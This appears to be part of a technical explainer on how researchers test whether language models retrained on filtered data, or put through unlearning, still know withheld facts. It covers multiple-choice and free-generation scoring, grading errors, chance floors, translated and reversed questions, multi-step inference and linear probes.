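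| Also those that name both (the full text) | 46.6% (+6.6) | 61.6% (+7.4) |

Distractors are the wrong candidate answers, and hard distractors are the plausible rivals described earlier. The control model scored 47.2% against the hard distractors, roughly the same as the model trained on the full text.

### Chance and the empirical floor

With five candidates, a model that guesses should get about 100 of the 500 facts right (20%), with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The English-only model got 130 right, which is 3.4 standard errors above chance. Guessing would produce a score that high less than once in a thousand tries. A researcher using a significance test against 20% would conclude that this model knows some of the facts in Persian, a language it was not trained on. With the random distractors, it scored 31.4%, more than six standard errors above chance.

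The model's answers give little support to the objection that it knows these facts from English and can read just enough Persian to show it. In Persian, it was right on 27.5% of the 276 facts it got right in English and 24.1% of the 224 it got wrong in English, a difference of less than one standard error. Most of the excess over chance probably has other causes, such as right answers being more common phrases than their distractors, a leftover length bias, or small amounts of Persian in the English training data, just as GPT-2's contained some French.

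The test against 20% rules out only blind guessing. The useful null hypothesis is that the retrained model does no better than the empirical floor. The model trained without any mention of the subjects scores 6.9 standard errors above 20%, but only 2.2 standard errors above the English-only model. It has 32 more correct answers than that model, a difference of 6.4 points with a standard error of about 2.9. This is some evidence of knowledge, but it is far from overwhelming. Because both models answered the same questions, a paired test, which looks only at the facts that one model got right and the other got wrong, would be more precise.

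Oji and colleagues use the English-only score as their baseline when they discuss their results. But in the appendix that sets out their causal argument, they still assume that a model without the English facts would score 20%, which roughly doubles the apparent effect.

The floor depends on which model the researcher uses to set it. The same team trained a model on Persian alone and tested it in English, where it scored 32.8% against the hard distractors and 40.0% against the random ones. The 32.8% is about the same as the filtered model's 32.4% in Persian. An English-only model is also poor at reading Persian, so it may miss shortcuts that a fluent model would use. The floor for a retrained model should come from a model that never learned the withheld fact but is equally fluent in the language of the test, and it is probably somewhat higher than 26.0%.

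### Incomplete removal and English knowledge

The filtered models could have learned a fact from Persian text that the filter missed or from the English text, which the researchers never filtered. Only the first would mean that deletion failed. A model retrained from scratch could still learn a withheld fact from text in another language if its filter covered only one.

The strict filter best isolates transfer from English, because it leaves no mention of the subjects in the Persian text. In Persian, the model trained with this filter got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right, and 24.4% of the ones it didn't. This gap of 15.5 points is much wider than the English-only model's 3.4, and Oji and colleagues take it as a sign of limited transfer. The frequency data fit this reading. Among facts the model knew in English, accuracy was near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions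 in the English training text, and 46% to 51% for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million.

Some of the gap may not be due to transfer from English, since even the Persian-only model has a gap of 6.0 points on the hard distractors and 14.5 on the random ones. Some facts may be easy to guess in either language, or the model may have picked up enough English from Persian web pages to transfer facts from Persian to English. Getting a fact right in both languages therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model transferred it from English.

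Incomplete removal shows up in the rise from 32.4% to 40.0%, where the only difference is sentences that name the subject but not the object. The researchers' most direct evidence for it comes from the facts that each model got wrong in English, on which the score was 30.1% (71 of 236) under the light filter and 24.4% (59 of 242) under the strict one. That gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which is only suggestive. The control model, which kept all the evidence, also scored 30.1%, so deleting the sentences that name both subject and object had no visible effect on these facts.

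The 7.6-point step could have a different cause. Without any mention of Einstein in Persian, the model may not recognize his Persian name, and so may not be able to use what it learned about him in English. To check this, the researchers put the names back in neutral sentences that carry no information about the facts. If unfamiliar names had been lowering accuracy, it should have risen, but it fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. When they phrased the test as questions and answers, however, the model with the neutral sentences scored 2.9 points higher. The check is therefore inconclusive, and the 7.6 points are best read as an upper estimate of what the light filter left in.

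### Hard and random distractors

Cloze scoring doesn't show the model the options, but the researcher still has to choose them, and implausible wrong answers make the test easier. For places of death, Oji and colleagues asked for distractors such as cities where the person lived late in life, cities of exile, and the birthplace if people often confuse it with the place of death. With these options, a loose association between Einstein and Germany would favour Berlin over Princeton, where he died.

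Subtracting the floor removes only part of the effect of random distractors. The filtered model had learned enough Persian to use cues that the English-only model could not, such as matching a Persian name with an Iranian city.

Easier distractors can reverse a finding. Of the facts the strictly filtered model knew in English, it got 41.5% of the general ones and 25.0% of the Persian-related ones right in Persian against the hard distractors. Against the random distractors, it got 48.7% of the general facts and 55.2% of the Persian-related ones right. A researcher who used only the random set would conclude that facts about Persian subjects carry over from English better than the rest, although the typical Persian subject appears about 690 times less often in the English text. The hard-distractor result is also uncertain, because the model knew only about 24 of the Persian-related facts in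 English and the 25.0% comes from six correct answers.

Hard distractors can also hide a loss of knowledge. Accuracy at identifying which country a city is the capital of fell from 96% with the full Persian text to 48% under the strict filter. On places of death, every model scored near or below the floor in both languages, including the one trained on the full text, and the filter did not lower accuracy. Small changes would be hard to detect anyway, because each relation has 25 facts and each fact is worth four percentage points. For a fact like Einstein's death in Princeton, a low score from the filtered model would not show whether the filter had any effect, because the unfiltered model did no better.

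## Free generation

Free generation needs no distractors, so poorly chosen wrong answers can't distort the result. The result depends on how the researcher gets an answer from the model and grades it.

### Getting an answer

A base model may continue a question with more questions, so researchers put a few solved examples in the prompt or give the model an unfinished sentence such as "Albert Einstein died in". An instruction-tuned model, which is further trained on requests and replies, can respond to the question directly, though it often writes more than the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) used prompts that told such models to reply only with the right name, or with "None" if they could not answer. The researchers revised the wording until the replies were of the right kind, such as a person for "married to", and saw little change in performance after that. Instruction tuning makes answers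 easier to get, but it can also leak facts into the model, as Verga and colleagues found with their fine-tuning data.

The researcher must also choose how the model turns its probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so answers can vary between runs. If a model gives New York a probability of 40% and Princeton 35%, greedy decoding always produces New York, while sampling produces Princeton about one time in three. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, warns that greedy decoding alone may underestimate what a model still knows.

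Changing the prompt can also change the answer. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses this variation to sort facts into three groups. A fact is highly known if the model answers correctly whichever solved examples the prompt includes, maybe known if it answers correctly with only some of them, and unknown if it never answers correctly.

With enough samples, however, a model will produce facts it never learned. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured the expected score of the best of k sampled answers on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. A grading model checked whether each answer implied the reference answer. A model trained on the facts scored 0.288 with one sample and 0.886 with the best of 128, while a model trained without them scored 0.169 and 0.622. Because TOFU's authors are invented, the second model's scores are an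 empirical floor. A researcher who saw only the 0.622 might conclude that the model still knew most of the withheld facts.

Luck alone can produce scores like this. If each sample has a probability g of being right by chance, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is right is

1 − (1 − g)^k

With g = 1% and 128 samples, this comes to 72%. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example from a second benchmark that asks for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. A model trained without the news story wrote nonsense under greedy decoding, but one of its 64 samples gave the correct number, 669. The model may have guessed a number close to the old one. Comparing the share of correct samples with the floor model's share is a better test than checking whether any sample was correct. This comparison will still miss a fact that the model holds internally but almost never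 writes, which is one reason researchers use linear probes.

### Grading the answer

Exact match, the simplest grading method, accepts an answer only if it is the same as a reference answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared it with human judgments of 141 answers to general-knowledge questions. It accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%). Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, and for others the list of reference answers was incomplete or partly wrong. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. If the reference answer for where someone died is "Princeton", this rule would accept "He left Princeton and died in New York".

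A longer list of accepted answers helps, but researchers rarely think of every variant in advance. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found gaps in its list because many models gave the same valid synonym. For a withheld fact, the unfiltered model's rejected answers are a good place to look for missing variants.

Numeric answers need an accepted range. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cites a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The reference answer is 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. When Haas, Yona and colleagues rewrote the benchmark's numeric answers as ranges, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

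Some researchers measure how many words the answer shares with the reference. This works badly when the reference is a full sentence and only a small part of it states the fact, as in TOFU. The false answer "Albert Einstein died in Berlin" shares four of its five words with the correct sentence. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that word overlap gave high scores to false answers of this kind.

A second language model can instead judge whether the answer agrees with the reference. Such judges tend to be strict. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers checked a judge's decisions on legal answers. They considered 72% of the answers correct, but the judge accepted only 62.1%, rejecting 15% of the correct answers and accepting 3% of the wrong ones. Many of the rejected answers may have been true but less specific than the reference, like "New Jersey" for Einstein's place of death.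 Researchers should decide before the test whether such answers count as correct.

Many benchmarks ask the judge to sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The last category matters for a withheld fact because a model that says it doesn't know can't be right by luck. Haas and colleagues had a judge grade each response ten times, then read the responses whose grades varied most. The judge was inconsistent about hedged replies, claims that the information does not exist, and correct answers with extra details. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, the judge often marked wrong answers as not attempted. After the researchers added examples of this mistake to the judge's instructions, its agreement with human experts on whether an answer was incorrect or not attempted rose from 75.27% to 97.58%.

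Feng and colleagues also tested graders on a larger set of answers, 384 of which people had labelled correct or incorrect. The table shows the average credit that each grader gave to wrong answers and withheld from correct ones:

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Answer contains a reference answer | 5.8% | 28.4% |
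| Model judge, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Model judge, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| Model judge with evidence from Wikipedia | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Exact match did much worse here than on the first set, probably because many answers came from chat systems that write whole sentences. The last grader, the researchers' own, looks up evidence using only the question, so a wrong answer cannot influence the search.

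These errors affect a retrained model differently from an unfiltered one. If a model's true accuracy is t, and the grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share r of correct ones, the measured accuracy is

t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

Suppose the unfiltered model answers 40% of the questions correctly and the retrained model 2%. Given its error rates, the yes-or-no judge would score them at 33.7% and 4.3%, and more than half of the retrained model's score would come from wrong answers that the judge accepted. Exact match would score them at 7.8% and 1.3%, missing most of the unfiltered model's correct answers. It makes sense to use a judge and then read every answer from the retrained model that the judge marked correct, since there should be few.

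### Guessing rates

A blind guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only 1% of the time on a birth year if the model knows just the century. If the model also knows that Einstein published special relativity in 1905, it might narrow his birth year to 20 plausible years, which raises the rate to 5%. The rate is harder to calculate for places because models favour common answers, as Cao and colleagues found, so the empirical floor is the best estimate.

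By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model knows the fact by

P(correct | the model knows) / P(correct | the model guesses)

If a model that knows a fact always answers correctly, it is twice as likely as a model guessing at random to get a yes-or-no question right, 4 times as likely for a question with four options, and 100 times as likely for a birth year within a known century. A single correct birth year can therefore be better evidence than several correct multiple-choice answers.

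On a test of 100 birth years, a guessing model would get about one right, and five or more right only about 0.3% of the time. On 100 yes-or-no questions, it would get about 50 right, and 55 or more right 18% of the time.

A wrong answer is much weaker evidence than a correct one. A model that knows the fact may misunderstand the question, follow a more common phrase such as "died in New York", or give a correct answer that the grader rejects. If this happens 40% of the time, and a model that doesn't know the fact answers wrongly 99% of the time, a wrong birth year multiplies the odds that the model knows the year by 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.4. For a researcher who started at 50%, a wrong year would lower the probability of knowledge only to 29%, while a correct year would raise it to 98%.

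### Filtering medical text by document and by token

Rathi and Radford tested one series of models with multiple choice, free generation and a measure based on how well the models predict text. They withheld the whole topic of medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In early experiments with ordinary web text, even the 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical benchmarks.

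The researchers trained classifiers to find the medical text and removed it in three ways:

- The document filter deleted every page that its classifier labelled medical, about 18% of the collection.
- Loss masking left the pages whole but excluded the medical tokens from the training signal, so the model read them without learning to predict them.
- Token removal also replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

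The last two are forms of token filtering. Only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens in the pages that the document filter deleted weren't medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical phrases scattered through other pages, just as French phrases were scattered through GPT-2's English training data. A token filter might cut the words about the aneurysm that killed Einstein from a biography of him and keep the rest.

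For the multiple-choice test, the researchers first fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on about 122,000 questions from general benchmarks, which raised accuracy on similar held-out questions from 23% to 66%. Without this step, the unfiltered model would probably have scored close to chance on the medical questions too, hiding any effect of filtering. After fine-tuning, all the filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They showed no noticeable loss in non-medical subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology for the token-filtered models. Cloze scoring of the models before fine-tuning gave similar results.

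The researchers also tried the question tests on their smaller models, but the unfiltered versions were too weak to show whether filtering made a difference. The multiple-choice and free-generation results therefore come from models of one size.

After training on 460,000 chat examples, the 1.8-billion-parameter models answered health questions that people often type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, judged whether each response was correct, relevant and in fluent English. The token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and relevant and fluent about a quarter as often. A figure caption in the same paper gives the drop in correctness as up to 20 times, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Document filtering had a milder effect. On general instructions without medical content, all the models did about equally well.

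A multiple-choice test could not have shown a tenfold drop. With four options, a model that has lost all its knowledge still scores about 25% by guessing, and even a perfect unfiltered model would score only four times as high. In free generation, a model without the knowledge scores much lower, though the judge's mistakes raise its score somewhat.

The result is also hard to interpret because the judge assessed whether each response was factually correct "in isolation", even if it didn't answer the question. The score is therefore closer to how often the models write true statements about medicine than to how often they answer correctly. The loss of fluency also complicates the result, since a model that can't write a sensible sentence about an illness can't state a fact about it.

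In the paper's sample responses, the unfiltered model correctly answered that adults usually get botulism from contaminated food. The document-filtered model also blamed food but listed the wrong bacteria, and the model trained with loss masking blamed bullying and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about temperatures, apparently taking "cold" to mean cold weather.

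Another sample question was whether lung cancer can be cured. The model trained with token removal answered "Yes", as the unfiltered model did, and then recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lungs out of sunlight. A grader who checked only the first word would have marked the answer correct. Asking for an explanation can expose a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question.

The third measure is the loss on medical research articles, which is the average negative log-probability that a model gives each token. A higher loss means that the model predicts the text less well. Because it needs no questions, the researchers could use it on models of every size. To make the differences easier to interpret, they converted them into training compute:

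1. Train unfiltered models of different sizes and record the compute and the medical loss of each.
2. Plot loss against compute on logarithmic scales and interpolate between the points.
3. Take a filtered model's loss and read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.
4. Divide the compute that the filtered model actually used by that amount.

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the compute. Both gaps grew with model size.

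The factor of 7,000 is probably less precise than it looks. The researchers scaled the training data with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A factor of 30 corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, well within the range they trained. A factor of 7,000 corresponds to about 22 million parameters, roughly a third the size of the smallest model they trained, so it seems to be an extrapolation.

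Rathi and Radford also point out that loss masking directly affects this measure, because training skips the prediction of medical tokens and the test scores the model on predicting them. A high loss could therefore partly mean that the model doesn't expect medical words, even if it picked up some medical knowledge by reading them. They added the question tests for this reason, and the drop in correct answers suggests that the models did lose knowledge. But the loss is averaged over every word in the articles, so it also reflects their vocabulary and style and can't show whether a model still knows a particular fact.

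## Paraphrased, translated and indirect questions

A model that answers "New York" when asked "Where did Einstein die?" may still answer "Princeton" when asked for his place of death. Apart from lucky guesses, the score on one wording is therefore a lower bound on what the model knows. Suppose a retrained model is asked about 100 withheld facts in two wordings and answers 30 correctly in each, 20 of them in both. It has given the right answer for 40 facts, and it might get others right in a third wording.

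Researchers can vary a question in four ways, and most of them require the model to know or do something besides recalling the fact:

| Variation | Question | Answer | What else the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | What was Albert Einstein's place of death? | Princeton | Nothing, if it understands the wording |
| Translation | Wo starb Albert Einstein? | Princeton | Some German |
| Reversal | Who died in Princeton? | Albert Einstein, among others | A link from the town to the man |
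| Extra step | In which US state did Albert Einstein die? | New Jersey | The location of Princeton |

### Consistency across wordings

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) used 328 fill-in-the-blank paraphrases for 38 relations to check whether models gave the same answer to each version. Consistency was poor in every model tested, though it varied a lot between relations. The models were of BERT's generation, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the measure is still useful.

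*UniArk* (2024) calculates consistency by dividing the number of pairs of wordings that get the same answer by the total number of pairs. Five wordings make ten pairs. If a model answers "Princeton" to three of them and "New York" to the other two, three pairs agree on Princeton and one on New York, so its consistency is 40%. A model that always answers "New York" scores 100%, so *UniArk* also measures consistency on correct answers only.

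A retrained model can answer every wording of a question correctly without knowing the withheld fact. If it has learned only that Einstein worked in Princeton, it may answer "Princeton" however it is asked where he died. Consistent answers across wordings rule out accidents of phrasing, such as a tendency to complete "died in" with "New York", but not a shortcut based on the subject.

Consistency also depends on the language. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found that two multilingual models were about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less so in other languages.

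### Wordings and languages after unlearning

The widest comparison of wordings and languages so far comes from research on unlearning. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script and 25 types of paraphrase. They fine-tuned three small multilingual models on facts about TOFU's invented authors, in one language at a time, then used unlearning to remove some of the facts in that language. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model without the removed facts, to serve as the empirical floor.

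They measured the length-corrected probability of the right answer and expressed what was left as a share of the original gain:

access left = (p_unlearned − p_floor) / (p_fine-tuned − p_floor)

A value of 0 means the unlearned model does no better than the floor, and a value of 1 means unlearning had no effect. The table shows how much of the gain three unlearning methods removed. SimNPO and GradDiff train the model to assign lower probability to the answers, while RMU disrupts its hidden states.

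| Method | Original language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

After unlearning with RMU, over a third of the gain remained on average when both question and answer were in another language, so a researcher who tested only in the original language would wrongly conclude that the facts were gone. Russian was most often the worst language for RMU, in 27 of 70 models. The 110.5% for GradDiff means that the unlearned models gave the right answers less probability than models that had never learned them. That is a sign of suppression, since ignorance alone would lower the probability only to the level of models that had never learned the answers.

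The same pattern appeared when the models wrote their own answers. In a related experiment, models learned the facts in six languages and then unlearned them in English only. Afterwards, 55% of their answers across six languages still revealed everything the researchers had tried to remove.

The way a question is written can also affect how likely the model is to give the right answer. In one example, researchers unlearned a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to under 0.001 for that spelling, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Hindi's own script. In another example, the right answer had a probability of 0.827 for an English request beginning "Tell me" and 0.621 for a "What is" question with the same content.

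Skow and colleagues compared types of paraphrase in pairs on the same questions, counting which type led the model to give the right answer a higher probability. After unlearning with SimNPO, changes of modal verb (for example, "Can you tell me where Einstein died?") won 67.6% of their comparisons, and changes in word order won 41.7%. But modal-verb changes had won 77.7% before unlearning, so their lead seems to come more from wordings that suit the models anyway than from a weakness in the unlearning. Only 28 questions had a modal-verb version.

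These gaps are probably larger than they would be in a retrained model, because unlearning trains a model against particular forms of a question and retraining does not. The first half of the experiment is more relevant, since it shows how a fact learned in one language spreads to others. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.82 in the training language. The average gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both the question and the answer were.

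If an English filter misses a Russian page about Einstein's death, an English question that expects an English answer might detect almost nothing, while a Russian question that expects "Принстон" could show that the model learned the fact. The problem is smaller between German and English because both spell the town's name the same way. The 0.09 average also includes many languages that the models can hardly read. On a reading test with four options, Llama 3.2 3B scored between 25% and 27% in Igbo, Somali and Amharic, which is near chance, so a wrong answer in those languages is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

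### Reversed questions

"Who died in Princeton?" has many right answers, including the logician Kurt Gödel. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains that the benchmark Elazar and colleagues built avoids this kind of problem by measuring consistency only for relations with one correct answer. Place of death meets that condition only when the question names the person and asks for the town.

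Adding detail to a question makes the answer unique, but it can also give the answer away. For example, a model that knows when Einstein died can answer "Which physicist died in Princeton in April 1955?" without knowing where he died. The researcher should also ask the question without the town, and count only the improvement that comes from including it.

Reversal can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with ambiguity. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts in each order, each in 30 paraphrases. Some facts always put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always put the description first. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes that the names and descriptions came from GPT-4 and that random pairing kept the facts from matching anything in the pretraining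 data. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, was then right this often:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The failure appeared in the model's probabilities as well as its written answers. When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same data, so cloze scoring would also have missed the fact. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra facts stated in both orders did not help, although models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

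Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they asked it to name the child of each parent in the 1,573 correct pairs, it succeeded on only 33%. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. They call this evidence tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained.

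The effect depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, and 0% for Llama, which is trained to predict the next word. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because of Zipf's law. Under this law, a few items account for most mentions and the rest are rare, so a rare fact may appear in only one order.

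The result of a test for a withheld fact may therefore depend on the word order of a single document that the filter missed. If the filter missed "Einstein died in Princeton", the retrained model may be able to answer where Einstein died but not which physicist died in Princeton. If it missed a town history that says "Princeton was where the physicist Albert Einstein died", the model may answer only the second question, and a researcher who asks only the first will then miss the knowledge. Famous facts appear in both orders in the full data, so the unfiltered model may answer both questions, and testing it may not reveal the problem.

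Unlearning can split the two directions as well. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, trained models to forget facts from Wikidata using direct questions only, and then tested the other kinds. The figures below show how much of the right answer the models' answers reproduced, from 0 to 1, before and after a method called NPO, which lowers the probability of the right answer:

| Model | Direct | Reworded | Reversed | Several steps |
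|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.926 | 0.894 | 0.904 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.791 | 0.594 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.270 | 0.002 |

For Llama, forgetting carried over to reworded questions almost completely but barely touched the reversed ones.

### Inference from scattered hints

A filter that deletes every statement of where Einstein died will leave hints behind. One page may mention that he fell ill at home in Princeton in April 1955, and another that he was cremated in nearby Trenton. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints by itself.

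They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with made-up labels, for example that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. The label stood for Paris, but this was not in any training document. The other four hidden cities were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and each of the five had 5,045 training examples. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer, and added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures memorized in pretraining.

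When asked which city the label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average over ten fine-tuning runs. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often it gave the same answer when asked about a different label. A model that had learned which five cities were involved, but not which label belonged to which city, would be right only about one time in five. The fine-tuned models also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, a question that requires working out the country first.

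The models seem to have reached the conclusion during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the relevant statements in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city task.

Several things limit what this means for a withheld fact:

- The model had thousands of clean, relevant hints per city, whereas a web corpus may hold a handful about Einstein's death, mixed with everything else.
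- It already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it.
- Results varied between runs and prompts, and the models struggled with more complex hidden structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so a small retrained model may do worse than either.
- The hints came from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. The researchers note that varied pretraining data could make this kind of inference harder or easier.

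They repeated one of their five tasks, a logic puzzle rather than the city task, on Llama 3 and got similar results. They concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to do this in cases that matter for safety, which would need much more complex inferences.

If a retrained model works out Princeton from hints, whether this counts as residual knowledge depends on why the researcher deleted the documents. A researcher who wants a model that cannot supply the fact should count it, because a user gets the same answer either way and the model can use the fact in further reasoning, as the food questions show.

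Someone who wants to know what the deleted documents taught the model has a reason not to count an inferred fact as a leftover, since that would wrongly suggest that the filter missed something. On this view, the remaining text was enough to reach the answer, so the deleted documents were not necessary, and the unfiltered model might have inferred the fact too. An inferred answer looks the same as one learned from a statement the filter missed, so the researcher has to search the remaining text for such statements to tell them apart.

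Either way, researchers have to distinguish an inference from a guess that happens to be right. John von Neumann also worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but he died in Washington. If researchers withhold both men's places of death and the model answers "Princeton" for both, it is probably giving their workplace.

### Questions that need an extra step

Asking for the US state in which Einstein died tests whether the model can use the fact, and this question is less likely than the direct one to match a memorized sentence. But a model can answer correctly without having learned where he died. If it has learned only that he lived in Princeton, it will answer "New Jersey", and it may do the same if it has learned only that his institute was there.

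In *GONE*, Dahal and colleagues suggest checking whether a model has forgotten that Einstein won a Nobel Prize by asking which physicist who developed relativity won one. Relativity is enough to identify Einstein, so a model that had never heard of his prize could answer correctly. A better question could not be answered from the other clues alone.

Wrong answers after unlearning are just as hard to interpret, because an evaluator who looks only at the later score would credit the method with failures that were there from the start. Before any unlearning, Mistral 7B's word overlap with the correct answers was only 0.418 on multi-step questions, against 0.747 on direct ones. The researchers had tried to keep only questions that the models could answer beforehand, so the word-overlap measure may account for part of the shortfall.

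As a control, researchers can ask the same kind of question about a fact the model is known to have. For example, Franklin Roosevelt died in Warm Springs, Georgia, far from his homes in New York and Washington. If the researchers kept the documents about his death in the training data, and the retrained model can say that he died in Warm Springs, they can ask it which state he died in. They should also ask which state Princeton is in. A model that fails either question lacks something other than the withheld fact.

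Repeating this over many control facts gives a rate to use in Bayes' rule. Suppose the model answers the two-step question correctly for 40% of the facts it knows, and a model without the facts gets 5% right. A wrong answer about a withheld fact then multiplies the odds that the model knows it by 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, which lowers an initial probability of 50% only to 39%. A correct answer multiplies the odds by 8, which raises 50% to 89%. But if a model that never learned where Einstein died would still say "New Jersey" 40% of the time, because he lived there, a correct answer is no evidence that the model knows the fact.

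### The best of many wordings

Since each wording gives only a lower bound, it is tempting to try many and count the fact as known if any of them works. This raises the rate of lucky hits in the same way as taking the best of many samples. If a model that doesn't know a place of death guesses it 5% of the time, and its guesses are independent across 20 wordings, the chance of at least one hit is

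1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Of 100 withheld facts, such a model would appear to know 64. With four-option questions, ten wordings are enough to reach 94%.

A model's guesses are not independent. One that favours New York will often give that answer whatever the wording, so the true rate is between 5% and 64%. Berglund and colleagues' 33% for GPT-4 shows a mild version of the problem, since it counts a question as answered if any of ten tries was right. Elsewhere they give 28%, apparently the average over the tries. The difference is small because a model rarely guesses a particular celebrity's name by luck.

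Skow and colleagues' worst-language figures are also maximums, taken over as many as 173 languages. These include any language in which the facts had raised the probability of the right answer by at least 0.05 over the floor. When the rise is only 0.05, a random error of 0.01 in the unlearned model's probability changes the access left by 20 percentage points, and picking the worst language favours errors that overstate the access left. The averages over languages are more reliable.

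Averaging over wordings, as Oji and colleagues did with their five Persian templates, avoids the problem but can hide a fact that the model gives in response to only one wording. A compromise is to require several correct answers. In the example above, a guessing model would get three or more of the 20 wordings right less than 8% of the time. The researcher can also pick the best wording using facts that stayed in the training data and use only that wording on the withheld facts. If the score is the best result over many wordings, the floor model needs the same number of tries.

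## Linear probes on hidden states

A retrained model may have learned a fact that no wording of the question brings out. A linear probe tests for the fact in the model's hidden states, so the model doesn't have to write an answer or rank the candidates. But the researcher must train the probe on examples with known answers, and the probe may learn the answers from those examples instead of reading them from the model.

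### Building a probe

For places of death, the procedure could look like this:

1. Collect people whose place of death is known, and pair each of them with the right city and a wrong one.
2. Run the model on each pair, for example "Where did Albert Einstein die? Princeton", and save the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
3. Label each hidden state as right or wrong.
4. Fit the probe to the labelled hidden states of some of the people, leaving the language model unchanged.
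5. Use a second group of people to choose the layer at which the probe works best.
6. Measure the probe's accuracy on a third group, which played no part in the earlier steps.

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that best separate the right pairs from the wrong ones. Many studies report the probe's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right pair above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

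A probe could also choose the city from a list, but it can only learn to choose cities that appear in its training labels. If nobody in the first group died in Princeton, the probe will get Einstein wrong even if the hidden states encode where he died. Judging pairs avoids this problem. For numeric answers, such as birth years, researchers fit a regression instead.

The groups in steps 4 to 6 must contain different facts, not just different wordings of the same facts. Suppose a researcher writes ten wordings of a question about each of 500 people and randomly assigns nine tenths of the 5,000 questions to the fitting set. That set will include about nine of the ten questions about Einstein. The remaining question produces a similar hidden state, so the probe can label it correctly just by associating Einstein with the label from the fitting set. This could work even on a model that was never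 trained on text about his death.

Related facts can leak in the same way. *Inside-Out*, whose probe is described below, includes questions about who is married to whom. The researchers made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Otherwise the probe could learn about Pierre Curie's wife from a question about Marie Curie's husband.

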